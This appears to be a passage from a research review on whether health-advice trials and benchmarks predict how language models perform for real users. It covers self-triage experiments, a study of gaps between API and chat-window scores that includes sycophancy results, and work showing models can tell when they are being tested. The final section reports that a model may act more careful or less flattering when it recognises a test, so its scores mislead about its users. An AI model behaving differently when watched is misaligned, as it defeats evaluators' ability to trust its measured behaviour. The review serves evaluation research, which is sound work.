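Three other trials are relevant to parts of the Oxford result, though none directly replicates it. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, report a March 2024 experiment with 600 people in Germany. Each participant read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. Participants then read advice that the researchers had already obtained and chose again, so the advice did not depend on what they told the model.

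Accuracy barely changed among people who read ChatGPT's advice, from 54.8% to 54.2%, but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among those who read the result from Ada, a symptom-checking app. ChatGPT had received the full description every time, so missing information can't explain the lack of improvement. The advice may have been wrong too often, or people may not have acted on it. Interviews with 24 other people lend some support to the second possibility, since some found the amount of information overwhelming. The Ada result is also relevant to the Oxford study because it shows that people do change their minds when the advice is good and clear enough.

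A Google trial tested the other half of the problem, getting information out of the user. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five assistants that ran on Gemini. One let the user lead, as an ordinary chat model would. The other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses, and they were on average 27.57% more accurate. It made no significant difference whether they asked the questions that doctors learn in training or chose their own.

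The participants had real symptoms, which makes the trial more realistic than the Oxford one, but its outcome measure is narrower. Breda and colleagues counted a success when the assistant's five suggestions included the diagnosis a participant had received from a clinician. They didn't measure what participants concluded or did. Only 1,228 participants reported such a diagnosis, and people who see a doctor may have clearer or more serious complaints than those who don't.

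Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results at Oxford largely to incomplete or misleading information from laypeople. The Oxford transcripts support this explanation for the first loss, but the model still named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, and more than half of the total loss came after that stage. An assistant that interviews users should help with the first stage, but whether it helps them choose among the suggestions is an open question.

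Incomplete requests are also common outside experiments. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations in public chat collections, reports that users may unintentionally leave out context, which can lead to misleading replies, and that they sometimes ask leading questions. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a randomised trial that a registry lists as completed, is closer to the Oxford design. It also uses written cases, and it compares laypeople who use a language model with others who search the internet. Its results should show whether the pattern holds in another health system.

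### The chat window and the API

Even the Oxford participants typed into the researchers' own page instead of ChatGPT itself. The page sent their messages to the models through APIs. Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how this choice affects a benchmark and found an average difference of 3.4 points between API and chat scores.

Between March and May 2026, the researchers compared seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, including GPT 5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, on nine benchmarks. Six benchmarks tested general ability, with questions that included MMLU's exam questions and a set of school mathematics problems, and the researchers used 858 of the most informative items from these six. The other three covered social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One program typed each question into a new chat window and another sent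 it to the API within seconds. The researchers repeated this five times.

All seven systems scored lower in the chat window, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The larger drop about equals the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. Results on individual benchmarks varied much more. GPT 5.4 Thinking lost 19.0 points on WinoGrande, where a model must work out which of two nouns a sentence refers to.

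The largest difference, 28.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, was on the sycophancy test. The test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A system fails if it sides with the poster in both the original post and a version with the roles reversed. A developer who tested only through the API would have greatly underestimated sycophancy in the product.

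The order of the systems also changed, and the rank correlation between API and chat scores averaged 0.52 across the benchmarks. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on the factual reliability test, where scores ranged from 12% to 63%. API scores therefore predict chat performance well enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but not to rank close competitors, which is what people usually use leaderboards for.

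Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the chat results by adjusting the API. Chat products add hidden instructions to each conversation, but including publicly circulated versions of these in the API requests shrank the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (This average ignores direction, so it is larger than 3.4.) Changing how long the models could reason, or how random their answers were, also made little difference. The cause is unknown, but the companies may run slightly different models in the chat products and the API.

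The 3.4 points are also a poor estimate of what users lose. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers switched off memory and tools such as web search, or in Gemini's case told the model not to search. Many people have these features on, and with search a chat product could easily beat the bare API on factual questions. The study also used standard test items instead of realistic questions, so it shows only how a realistic setting affects answers to those items.

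### Models that recognise a test

Unrealistic wording can also change how a model behaves. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from benchmarks and some from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both did better on transcripts of models carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. Later that year Chaudhary and colleagues found that the same distinction was clearer in the internal activity of larger models, across 15 open-weight models, so current models can probably tell the two apart more reliably. Stiff template questions and suspiciously complete requests look like tests, and a model that is more careful or less flattering in response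 will get a score that doesn't apply to its users. The effect is probably small for plain factual questions, since recognising a test doesn't supply a missing fact, and larger for habits such as admitting uncertainty or agreeing with the user.
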